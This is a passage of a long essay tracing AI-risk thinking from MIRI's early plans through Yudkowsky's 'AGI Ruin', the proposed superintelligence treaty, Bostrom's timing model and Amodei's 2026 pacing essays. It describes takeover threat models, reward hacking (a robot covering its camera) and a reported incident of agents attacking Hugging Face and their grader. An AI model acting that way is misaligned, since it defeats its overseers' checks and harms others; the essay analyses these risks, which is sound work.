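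MIRI's statement of purpose changed in a similar way. Until 2006 it aimed to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. Its later mission, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, was to develop "formal tools for the clean design and analysis of general-purpose AI systems". This mission does not commit MIRI to building an AI.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on research priorities for AI. Thousands of people signed it, including Russell, Stephen Hawking and the founders of DeepMind. The signatories asked for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that the systems should do what we want them to do. In an attached document, Russell and two co-authors described four areas of this research: verification (whether engineers built a system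 correctly), validity (whether they built the right system), security (how to keep attackers out) and control (how people can fix a system after it starts to go wrong).

The letter doesn't predict when superhuman AI will arrive. It keeps some of the old hope, saying that the end of disease and poverty might be within reach, but people could doubt that and still sign. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, and in 2015 it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects.

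Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues went further in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design, and thought that people could discuss these productively without extreme scenarios. Their main example was a cleaning robot, which might fail in five ways:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (negative side effects).
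- It gets its reward for seeing no mess, so it covers its camera (reward hacking).
- It cannot ask a person about every object it might throw away, so it has to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight).
- It experiments by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It learned to clean in a factory and uses the same harsh methods in an office (distributional shift).

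The covered camera is a small version of Yudkowsky's AI that pursues its reward by filling the Solar System with numbers. A graduate student can run an experiment on the robot and publish the result without taking a position on whether Yudkowsky's scenario could happen. But a fix for a cleaning robot may not work on a machine that understands the fix and can get around it, so a pessimist would say that studying the robot leaves out the part of the problem that kills people.

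Bostrom had another reason to welcome calmer language. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, he said that AI developers and people working on AI safety needed to be on the same side, and ideally would become a single community. He worried that developers might feel others were painting them as villains.

### The money

MIRI's largest institutional supporter in these years was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 had advised donors not to give to the institute, ran Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined it as a research analyst after he left MIRI in 2015.

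Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 but had serious doubts about its research. MIRI (2016) called the grant its largest so far. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the technical advisers saw less promise in MIRI's mathematical agenda than in other approaches. They agreed that the agenda would probably be of little use if deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, led to transformative AI within two decades. The objection was shrewd, since ten years later the most capable systems are all products of deep learning.

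The grants nevertheless grew. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3,750,000 over three years, after an outside machine-learning researcher had praised one of its papers. In February 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years for work that included "alignment research". With the earlier grant, these come to $6.9 million, and a further award of about $7.7 million followed in 2020. According to the EA Forum, the total was over $14.7 million by July 2022. The 2017 grant provided $1.25 million a year, more than four times what the institute had earned from program services in 2012, the year of its last Summit.

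The grants are weak evidence that the new vocabulary brought in money. Karnofsky had taken the institute seriously enough in 2012 to write a long critique, and he objected to its arguments and competence, not its name. Deep learning had also begun to produce striking results, which made powerful AI easier to imagine whatever people called it. The words probably mattered more to academics, who could now sign a letter or write a paper without endorsing Kurzweil.

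### What became of the hopeful

Peter Thiel, who expected a great deal from technology, wrote in his 2012 endorsement of Miller's *Singularity Rising* that progress might rise into "a booming curve" or stop at "an existential zero". Bostrom had seen both possibilities for longer. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* traces his ideas back two decades, to when he became a transhumanist, and quotes his comparison of humanity to small children playing with a bomb.

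| Person | Before 2013 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and from about 2002 only a Friendly one | Wrote in 2022 that humanity would almost certainly not survive it |
| Bostrom | Joined the transhumanists, but by 2003 put avoiding extinction ahead of speed | Made the case for the danger in *Superintelligence* |
| Muehlhauser | Worked "toward a positive Singularity" | Directed grants for AI governance at Open Philanthropy |
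| Jaan Tallinn | Gave money to the institute and valued the Summit for spreading its ideas | Co-founded the Future of Life Institute |
| Shane Legg | Co-founded DeepMind to build AGI, and in 2011 called AI his number one risk for the century | Signed the 2015 letter and went on building |
| Thiel | Helped to fund the Summit and wanted faster innovation | Turned on those who would restrain AI, in lectures on the Antichrist |
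| Ben Goertzel | Wanted to build early AGIs and study their ethics by experiment | Was still unconvinced by the warnings, and founded SingularityNET in 2017 |
| Kurzweil | Expected the Singularity in 2045 | Told readers of *Time* in 2014 not to fear AI, though he accepted that it had dangers |

Hardly any of the people in the table changed their minds about the danger when the words changed. Yudkowsky had changed his a decade earlier, and Bostrom, Tallinn and Legg were worried well before 2013. The table suggests that people's choice of words came to reflect how worried they were. Goertzel and Kurzweil kept the word "singularity" and most of their optimism, while the people who were most afraid mostly stopped using the word.

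David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, does not fit this pattern. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he says he has "singularitarian" printed on his business card, but he means something different by it than Yudkowsky did in 2000. Wood's singularitarian thinks that AGI is possible, that it could arrive within a few decades and be very hard to control, and that it could turn out "catastrophically dreadful" or "wonderfully beneficial". He rejects the idea, which Yudkowsky mistakenly held in 1997, that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical. In his view, clever people are often not good, a machine's idea of the best ethics might not match ours, and the machine somebody actually builds may have defects.

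In Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, Wood complains that the word "singularity" draws sniggers and rolling eyes, and he blames a "shadow" of distortions around the concept. He kept the word, although for another project he moved "transhumanist" into the background because it provoked hostile reactions. One of his 21 principles is to halt development if people do not uphold the others. His example shows that Bostrom and Yudkowsky could have kept "singularity" and still warned people about AI, but they dropped it because they thought it got in the way.

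### MIRI loses confidence in its research

AI safety had become more respectable, but the problem MIRI cared about remained unsolved. In 2017 MIRI began new research on building AI systems that people could understand better than deep learning allows, and in 2018 it said it would keep most of the results private. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director, reported that this research had "largely failed", and neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work. Because MIRI had published so little, outsiders could not judge whether the idea or the execution was at fault.

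On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post announcing a new MIRI strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, so people should help it die with a little more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so that each doubling of the odds earns one point. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one point, and so does raising it from 40% to 57%, although the second increase adds about 170 times as much probability.

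This unit is a strange guide to where effort does the most good, because expected lives saved depend on the probability of survival, not its logarithm. Yudkowsky didn't need it to justify the effort either, since with about eight billion people alive, even an extra 0.1% chance of survival would save eight million lives in expectation. The measure had more to do with conduct. He feared that people who thought only a miracle could save them would assume the miracle, or do something unethical and desperate. Someone who counts points can face the world as it is and make it slightly less hopeless. At the end, an imagined reader asks whether this is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky says "of course", then calls it a preview of what he may need to say later, and leaves readers to decide which to believe.

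He removed the ambiguity on 5 June with "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which has 43 numbered points. He set a low bar for success. He would accept an AGI that did something important enough to save the world with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. The main steps of his argument are these:

1. AI will not stop at the human level. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, overtook all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. A system far above us in general intelligence could overpower us with little more than an internet connection, for example by getting laboratories to make molecules that assemble into nanotechnology.
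2. People have to succeed on the first critical try. Scientists usually learn from failure, but a failure with a system that can kill everyone leaves nobody to learn from it.
3. A weak, safe AI doesn't help, because other developers will soon build a dangerous one. Somebody would have to use an AGI for a "pivotal act" that stops them. His stand-in example was to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. An AI able to do that is already dangerous.
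4. Developers can only train an AI where its mistakes are survivable, and then have to hope that its good behaviour carries over to situations where they are not.
5. Training for a goal does not reliably put that goal into the machine. Natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes, and humans invented contraception.
6. Nobody can check the result. Researchers cannot read a goal out of the enormous arrays of numbers inside a neural network, and people cannot tell whether a plan is safe if they are not clever enough to follow it.

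He added that the field of AI safety was not making useful progress on any of this. He thought researchers chose problems they could expect to solve and avoided the lethal ones. If so, the academic acceptance of the previous seven years had done little to improve humanity's chances of survival.

Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI on its 2012 logic result and later led alignment research at OpenAI, replied that month with a long list of agreements and disagreements. He agreed that AI might well take over and that developers were not on track to prevent it. He also agreed that nobody gets a second chance after a catastrophe, but he thought Yudkowsky had confused this with being unable to study deception and other failures in weaker systems first. Christiano expected AI to transform research before any single system could overpower humanity, which would give people capable help with the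 problem. This disagreement is close to the dispute with Goertzel about speed, but gradual progress may not be enough. If a system behaves well only until it is strong enough not to have to, studying weaker versions will mislead researchers about how it will later behave.

Parts of the list go back to Yudkowsky's plan of January 2000, in which an AI would build nanotechnology within days and use it to disarm the world. In 2022 the pivotal act took almost the same form, but its main purpose was now to stop other people from building AI. He still did not think people could simply agree to stop. GPUs were everywhere, researchers kept publishing better algorithms, and he expected several more developers to be able to destroy the world within about two years of the first. He had already said in a 2016 interview with Horgan that he could not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay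 AI for very long.

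## 2023 to 2026: calls for a halt, and the return of the word "singularity"

In June 2022 Yudkowsky saw no realistic way to hold AI back for long, but less than ten months later he asked governments to try. An open letter had called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky refused to sign it. In an article for TIME on 29 March 2023, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for far too little.

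### "Shut it all down"

Yudkowsky thought that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He thought people could survive, but only with preparation and new science. AI research had taken more than sixty years to reach the abilities of 2023, and he guessed that making a superhuman mind safe, in the minimal sense of not killing everyone, could take at least half as long. If it took thirty years, a six-month pause would cover less than 2% of that time.

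He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the cap over the years because better algorithms let people do more with less computing power. He might have exempted AI that works only on biology and never learns to talk or plan, but he would have dropped that exception if it complicated the ban.

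Critics focused on what Yudkowsky wrote about enforcement. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it from the air, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. In notes added over the next two days, he replied that he meant conventional strikes and the nuclear risk came from possible retaliation. He thought countries should announce in advance what they would fight over, because confusion about this had helped to start both world wars. He cited Israel's 1981 air raid on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

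This reasoning holds up if the cluster would almost certainly kill everyone, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. It gets much weaker as the chance of the cluster killing everyone falls. A government that gave the cluster a 1% chance of doing so and the raid a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war would face a very hard choice, and would have to rely on intelligence reports that could be wrong.

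Yudkowsky did not expect governments to do any of this. He expected everyone to die, and said he had spent twenty years trying to create better options than this last resort. But friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the danger, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build such AI. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because he found it saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years.

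In its January 2024 mission update, MIRI (2024) saw "a glimmer of hope" in the way ChatGPT and other developments had opened up discussion of extinction, including among policymakers. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to hold back frontier AI for a very long time. It therefore put public communication and policy ahead of technical research. The objective, according to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024), was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By December, MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended this research.

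### The book and the treaty

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president, made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). The title omits their condition that the AI be built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. MIRI's governance researchers quote this condition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

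The book's argument starts with how developers make a modern AI. They let an automatic process adjust billions of numbers until the output scores well, rather than writing the system line by line. As a result, nobody chooses what the finished system aims at, and nobody can work out its aims by reading the numbers. Training on hard tasks also rewards persistence, because a system that gives up scores badly. Training therefore produces a machine that pursues goals, but those goals only need to have coincided with high scores during training.

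The authors compare this to the human taste for sweet things, which helped our ancestors find energy-rich food but now also draws people to sweeteners that contain hardly any energy. A superintelligence would likewise have new ways to satisfy whatever odd preferences it ended up with, and few of these would leave room for people. Humanity would lose a fight against it. Any method of making it safe would also have to work the first time, on a system more capable than any that developers had tested it on.

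Much of the argument depends on how far the sweetener comparison holds. People who train AI systems know that a system can learn something slightly different from what they wanted. The book's argument requires the stronger claim that in a very capable system the difference will be large enough to kill everyone. Natural selection is an uncertain guide to this because developers, unlike evolution, can examine and correct what they are producing, and they also train their systems on a vast amount of human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that such corrections only work on a system too weak to get around them.

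The book's website offers governments *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its main terms are:

- No member may develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.
- Nobody in a member country may train an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Anyone who plans to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ must report the run in advance, and a new international agency can refuse or pause it.
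- Within 120 days, members move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared sites that inspectors can visit. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Countries that stay out may not own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them.
- The agency can allow exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars, if two-thirds of its council agree.

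The limits on chips and training fit together fairly well. At their full rated speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold and two years to reach the banned level, so a group that hid a cluster just under the chip limit could make only slow progress. The authors call their numbers best guesses.

The treaty also restricts research into better algorithms, because otherwise a small cluster would become more dangerous every year. This part looks much harder to enforce, because satellites and power bills can reveal a data centre but not people working on algorithms. Politics is another obstacle. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat on the agency's 15-member council, but no member would have a veto. Most decisions would need only a majority, and a few, such as appointing the agency's head or allowing exceptions, would need two-thirds.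 The United States, China and Russia rarely accept such terms on matters of security.

In November 2025, MIRI's governance researchers wrote their own version, which would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. For readers who put the risk of extinction at "only" 10%, they also asked how governments should respond to a risk of that size. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, kept the institute's estimate that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

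### What became of the plan of 2000

| | Yudkowsky in 2000 | Yudkowsky and MIRI, 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Opposed bans, which he thought would push research into secret projects and rogue states | Want a worldwide ban with inspections, backed by force |
| Speed | Hoped for a Singularity in 2005 or 2010 | Want to wait for decades |
| Who should build it | A small non-profit, without asking the public | Nobody for now, including governments and armies |
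| What makes waiting dangerous | A war fought with nanotechnology | Somebody building a superintelligence in the meantime |

The position on regulation has reversed. In 2000, Yudkowsky was ready to go underground if governments banned AI, and the draft treaty's inspectors would look for people who did that. He had accepted arms control only for weapons that already existed. The draft treaty takes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of its precedents, even though nobody has invented superintelligence yet.

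Yudkowsky's old worry about secret projects was reasonable, but it may be less serious now. The plan of 2000 needed a supercomputer for only a few days at the very end, so an inspector would have had little to find. Today's methods need large clusters from the start. Yudkowsky lost hope in the alternative to a ban, and then noticed that the public was more willing to listen than he had expected. Nothing in the article or in MIRI's updates suggests that he changed his mind because he had learned that bans work better than he used to think.

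He already accepted the use of force in 2000, when he planned an AI that would disarm the world without telling anyone. In 2023 he wanted governments to do something similar with computer chips, but to announce it first, which would give other people a chance to say no.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty without an end date, but Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. They suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" to help the world through the transition. Yudkowsky has wanted to raise human intelligence since 1996, and he still does, though he has dropped his plan for a seed AI.

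It also fits a delay of decades, since engineered children would need about twenty years to grow up. Unlike a machine, they would at least start with human values. But Yudkowsky learned in 2002 that greater intelligence does not automatically make a mind better, so some of the supergeniuses might decide to build the machine early, as he once did.

In its January 2024 update, MIRI wrote that if people lose control of AI, it expects human extinction and the loss of "the future's potential value". The second loss matters so much to MIRI only because it still thinks the future could be very good. In *TIME*, Yudkowsky also worried that developers might accidentally create conscious digital minds, and wrote that such minds should have rights and that nobody should own them.

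### The hopeful singularity comes back

While MIRI was asking governments to halt AI development, other people were using hopeful language about the singularity again. Ray Kurzweil had never given it up. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept his old dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, by which time he expects people to have merged with machines.

A newer movement, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", began among technology enthusiasts online in 2022. Its supporters want companies to develop AI and other technologies as fast as possible, and trust markets to deal with the results. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that if slowing AI down led to deaths it could have prevented, those deaths were "a form of murder". Ben Goertzel had made the same point in 2010, using his grandmother as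 an example. Yudkowsky in 2000 would have shared the urgency but not the trust in markets, because he was hurrying to get one particular machine built before competition over nanotechnology ended in war.

The word "singularity" returned to the centre of the AI industry in June 2025, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity* on his blog. Altman (2025) wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. He expected systems that produce new scientific insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. He predicted that intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant in the 2030s, but that people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

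Altman's singularity combines the three meanings that Yudkowsky separated in 2007. The event horizon is Vinge's idea, though Altman predicts year by year what lies beyond it. The "one smooth curve" of progress is Kurzweil's. Altman also describes an early form of Good's intelligence explosion when he points out that researchers already use AI to do AI research faster, which he calls a "larval version" of self-improvement. He adds that robots may soon build more robots, and data centres more data centres. His gentle singularity hardly counts as one by this report's definition, because he expects living through it to feel "impressive but manageable".

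Altman proposes two steps for dealing with the danger. People should first solve the alignment problem, to robustly guarantee that AI systems act on what humanity really wants in the long term. They should then make superintelligence cheap and spread it widely, so that no person, company or country controls too much of it. The order is sensible, and Yudkowsky could accept it. But Altman doesn't say how to solve alignment, or what should happen if the takeoff he has just announced comes before it is solved. He compares misaligned AI to social media feeds that keep people scrolling against their own interests. A society can fix a bad feed after noticing the harm, but MIRI's argument is about an AI that people would get no second chance to fix.

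Fortune (2025) reported that people argued hotly about Altman's claim on social media, and said that new research might support it. *Thanks For the Memos* thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, "when very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine".

### Bostrom counts the living

Bostrom's 2026 paper also revived the argument that delay would cause deaths, and added a model. In 2003 he had counted everyone who might ever live, which made even enormous delays worthwhile. The 2026 paper counts only people alive today. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that 170,000 people already die each day, and that everyone alive will eventually die if nobody builds it. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal heart disease, where waiting is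 also dangerous.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A superintelligence that goes well cures ageing and lowers everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising the average to about 1,400 years. Launching now raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

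That threshold marks the risk below which average life expectancy rises, but it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. A 97% chance of immediate death and a 3% chance of 1,400 years average out at 42 years, but few people would take that bet. Bostrom goes on to more complicated versions of the model in which additional years count for less the more of them a person has. The threshold also depends on how much medicine improves. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, his formula puts the threshold at 33%.

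The simple model compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk, he finds that the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. If the risk is low, it is best to launch at once or wait a few months at most. The best delay is also fairly short if safety improves very fast, because the danger is soon gone, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when safety improves at a rate between these extremes. If the risk is extremely high and research does nothing to reduce it, the best choice is never to launch. The best delay is longer if people care less about years further in the future.

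For many of these settings, Bostrom advises developers to get to AGI quickly and then pause briefly before they fully deploy it. He also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

The thirty years that Yudkowsky mentioned in *TIME* can go into the same kind of model. Suppose the chance of surviving a launch today is 1%, and thirty years of work would raise it to 50%. With a constant death rate that gives people 40 more years on average, about 47% of those alive now would live to see the delayed launch. Waiting would still raise the average remaining life of people alive today from 14 years to about 350. But if the chance of surviving is already 50%, waiting thirty years loses slightly more life than it saves, even if it removes the danger completely. Bostrom's arithmetic therefore doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because the result depends on how likely disaster is today and whether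 thirty years of work would help.

Bostrom's conclusions also depend on leaving out everyone not yet born, who would gain from safety and lose little from delay. In a forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he had planned to cover that perspective too, and that other important factors affect which timeline is best overall. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström credits Bostrom with great influence on him but still reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

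### Slowing down without stopping

By the autumn of 2026 Dario Amodei, who ran Anthropic, a leading AI company and the maker of Claude, was using the language of both hope and warning in the same essay. In 2016 he had written about misbehaving cleaning robots. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had described the dangers of AI as a rite of passage on the way to a civilisation that has "made it through to adulthood". He thought it odd that neither accelerationists nor safety advocates had given people something inspiring to fight for.

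*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September, opens with Amodei's belief that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He then says that companies must slow down how fast they improve their models, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei fears that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

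His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, a step Anthropic promised to take on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei asked for much less than Yudkowsky. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he said that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. He also thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones. Studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine" for research. Yudkowsky would reply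 that once a model is capable enough to be fully informative, it may be too late to study it.

The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to both of them. The agents targeted what scored them, which is roughly what the book would lead readers to expect from a system trained to score well. But nobody was hurt, and developers could learn from the mistake before a similar one killed anyone.

Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he doubted research itself would slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A Chinese state newspaper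 called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Amodei did want to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China during the slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord is voluntary. Under its terms, models should not hack into systems in unintended ways, a clear concern after July. Each company agrees to monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee it all. None of these four measures limits how fast a company may improve its models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"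 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage of the accord about building "a positive future for the American people and the world". The signatories add that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law as the technology develops.

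The same day, Trump ordered the US government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Bostrom had preferred "superintelligence" in 2014 partly because "singularity" sounded too utopian, and the draft treaty uses "superintelligence" for a deadly threat. The White House used it for the systems that companies were already selling and praised those systems for amplifying human ingenuity, so the term had gained some optimistic associations too.

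In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and outlines a law with five principles. Companies would have to assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development in general and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process that in 2000 Yudkowsky had wanted to start.

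Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If he means this, he and Yudkowsky mostly disagree about whether anyone knows how to build a safe superintelligence, or can learn in time. Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because he thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. In early December, Zvi complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

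## Which parts of the salvation critique fit warnings of catastrophe

Amodei thinks developers can learn to build AI safely, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a catastrophe. Several critics have called this expectation of catastrophe a religion too, even though its believers have little to look forward to.

Four of the six claims in the salvation critique don't depend on a happy ending: that the present order ends soon, that a power above humanity decides everything, that a small group knows what is coming, and that the dates slip while nothing counts against the belief. Critics mostly support these claims by showing that the warning resembles old stories about the end of the world, or that the people who spread it behave like a sect, but both could be true even if the warning is correct.

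### The end of the present order

The catastrophe view predicts an end. Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and Soares above 95%, according to the magazine Arc.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compared such warnings with religious prophecy step by step. In Thelot's outline, a millenarian story starts with a corrupted world and a prophecy. A time of trials follows, which usually leaves only the worthy, and then humanity's survival is at stake. A higher power steps in, and a utopia follows. In the AI version, the corruption is people's imperfect bodies, and the prophecy is that technology will free them from those bodies. Machines take their jobs, a misaligned superintelligence threatens to end the species, a brilliant researcher solves alignment, and everyone lives in abundance.

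The salvation critique describes some people in Silicon Valley well, but it fits Yudkowsky only loosely. The parts that fit him best are the threat to humanity's survival and the call to act on a warning. The promise of freedom from the body belongs to the hopeful version of the story, and extinction would kill the worthy along with everyone else. Yudkowsky also doesn't expect a researcher to save everyone in time, which is why he asks governments for a treaty.

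Thelot concludes that the similarities make the warnings less important for policy and more interesting as an expression of old, repressed anxieties. This doesn't follow. One of Thelot's own examples is a secular version of the story in which scientists work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and one probably killed off most of the dinosaurs. A government that ignored an astronomer's warning because it sounded like the Book of Revelation would be making a serious mistake.

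The likeness has some use as evidence. If people are drawn to stories about the end of the world, many would believe in an AI catastrophe whether or not one was coming, so the number of believers is weaker evidence than it seems. But this is no reason to think the warning is false, and it doesn't affect the strength of the arguments for it.

Some people inside the movement noticed the resemblance long ago. A participant in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* wrote in a diary in 2005 that dreams of a technological utopia are a lot like religious stories of salvation, only more plausible. The participant also thought that people easily associate immortality, nanotechnology and superintelligence with religion, and would do so even if all three turned out to be real. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the 2025 book, argues more bluntly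 that the only question that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct.

### A power above humanity

The charge that AI takes the place of a god is easiest to make against the optimists. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, criticised both the hopes and the fears. Farrell (2025) reviewed the book in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* and quoted Becker's name for the shared creed, an "ideology of technological salvation". Its followers believe they need only align the AI and avert the apocalypse, and technology will do the rest. Farrell added that officials had picked up the language. Jake Sullivan spoke of AI's "potentially god-like powers" shortly before he stepped down as US national security adviser.

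In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, Becker mocked Sam Altman's idea that a superintelligence could solve climate change if people asked it for three things. He described the plan as building an ill-defined machine that nobody knows how to build and asking it for three wishes. Becker also started to say "godlike superintelligence", then took it back, calling it a bad word to use.

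Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a sharper version of the charge, about method, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares build "extensive theories about nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings" out of abstract reasoning, and called this closer to theology than to science. They meant that nobody can test the theory, not only that the arguments sound religious or are wrong. Belief in a flat Earth is also wrong, but it at least starts from something people see. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and would lose a great deal if AI were halted, but that doesn't make their argument wrong.

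The argument for a decisive power needs nothing supernatural. A Lawfare review of the book quotes its example of the chess program Stockfish. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Stockfish "wants" to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning. They don't need to claim anything about what goes on inside it. No human can beat the best chess programs, yet nobody considers them divine. The argument depends on whether a machine could be as far ahead of people in the world at large as those programs are at chess. Yudkowsky and Soares also treat this power as a technology that people could keep from being built, and the treaty they propose would try to do that by counting computer chips.

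Becker replies that no science supports the idea that such a machine is coming. If he is right, the catastrophe is not close. Farrell agreed in June 2025 and said that most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, did not expect current methods to produce a self-improving AGI any time soon. This objection is weaker now because AI systems help to build their successors, as Amodei reported in September 2026. But a system that helps engineers is still a long way from one that redesigns itself alone.

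Barnett and colleagues make a better objection, that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, they point out, would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through the same middle range, where people can watch them fail and correct them. Genetically enhanced humans would likewise go through many generations before they could defeat everyone else, so nobody would say genetic engineering has to be safe on the first try.

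Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if you tried to enslave a brood of young dragons, it would not matter much whether they grew up quickly or slowly, because once grown they would act together to kill you. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing up slowly would make them safer. That is fair, but Microsoft isn't a much better guide to AI, because it consists of people who would themselves die in a catastrophe and whom the police can arrest.

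Barnett and colleagues' best evidence is that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. This progress is real, but it was made on systems too weak to resist correction.

### The people who know

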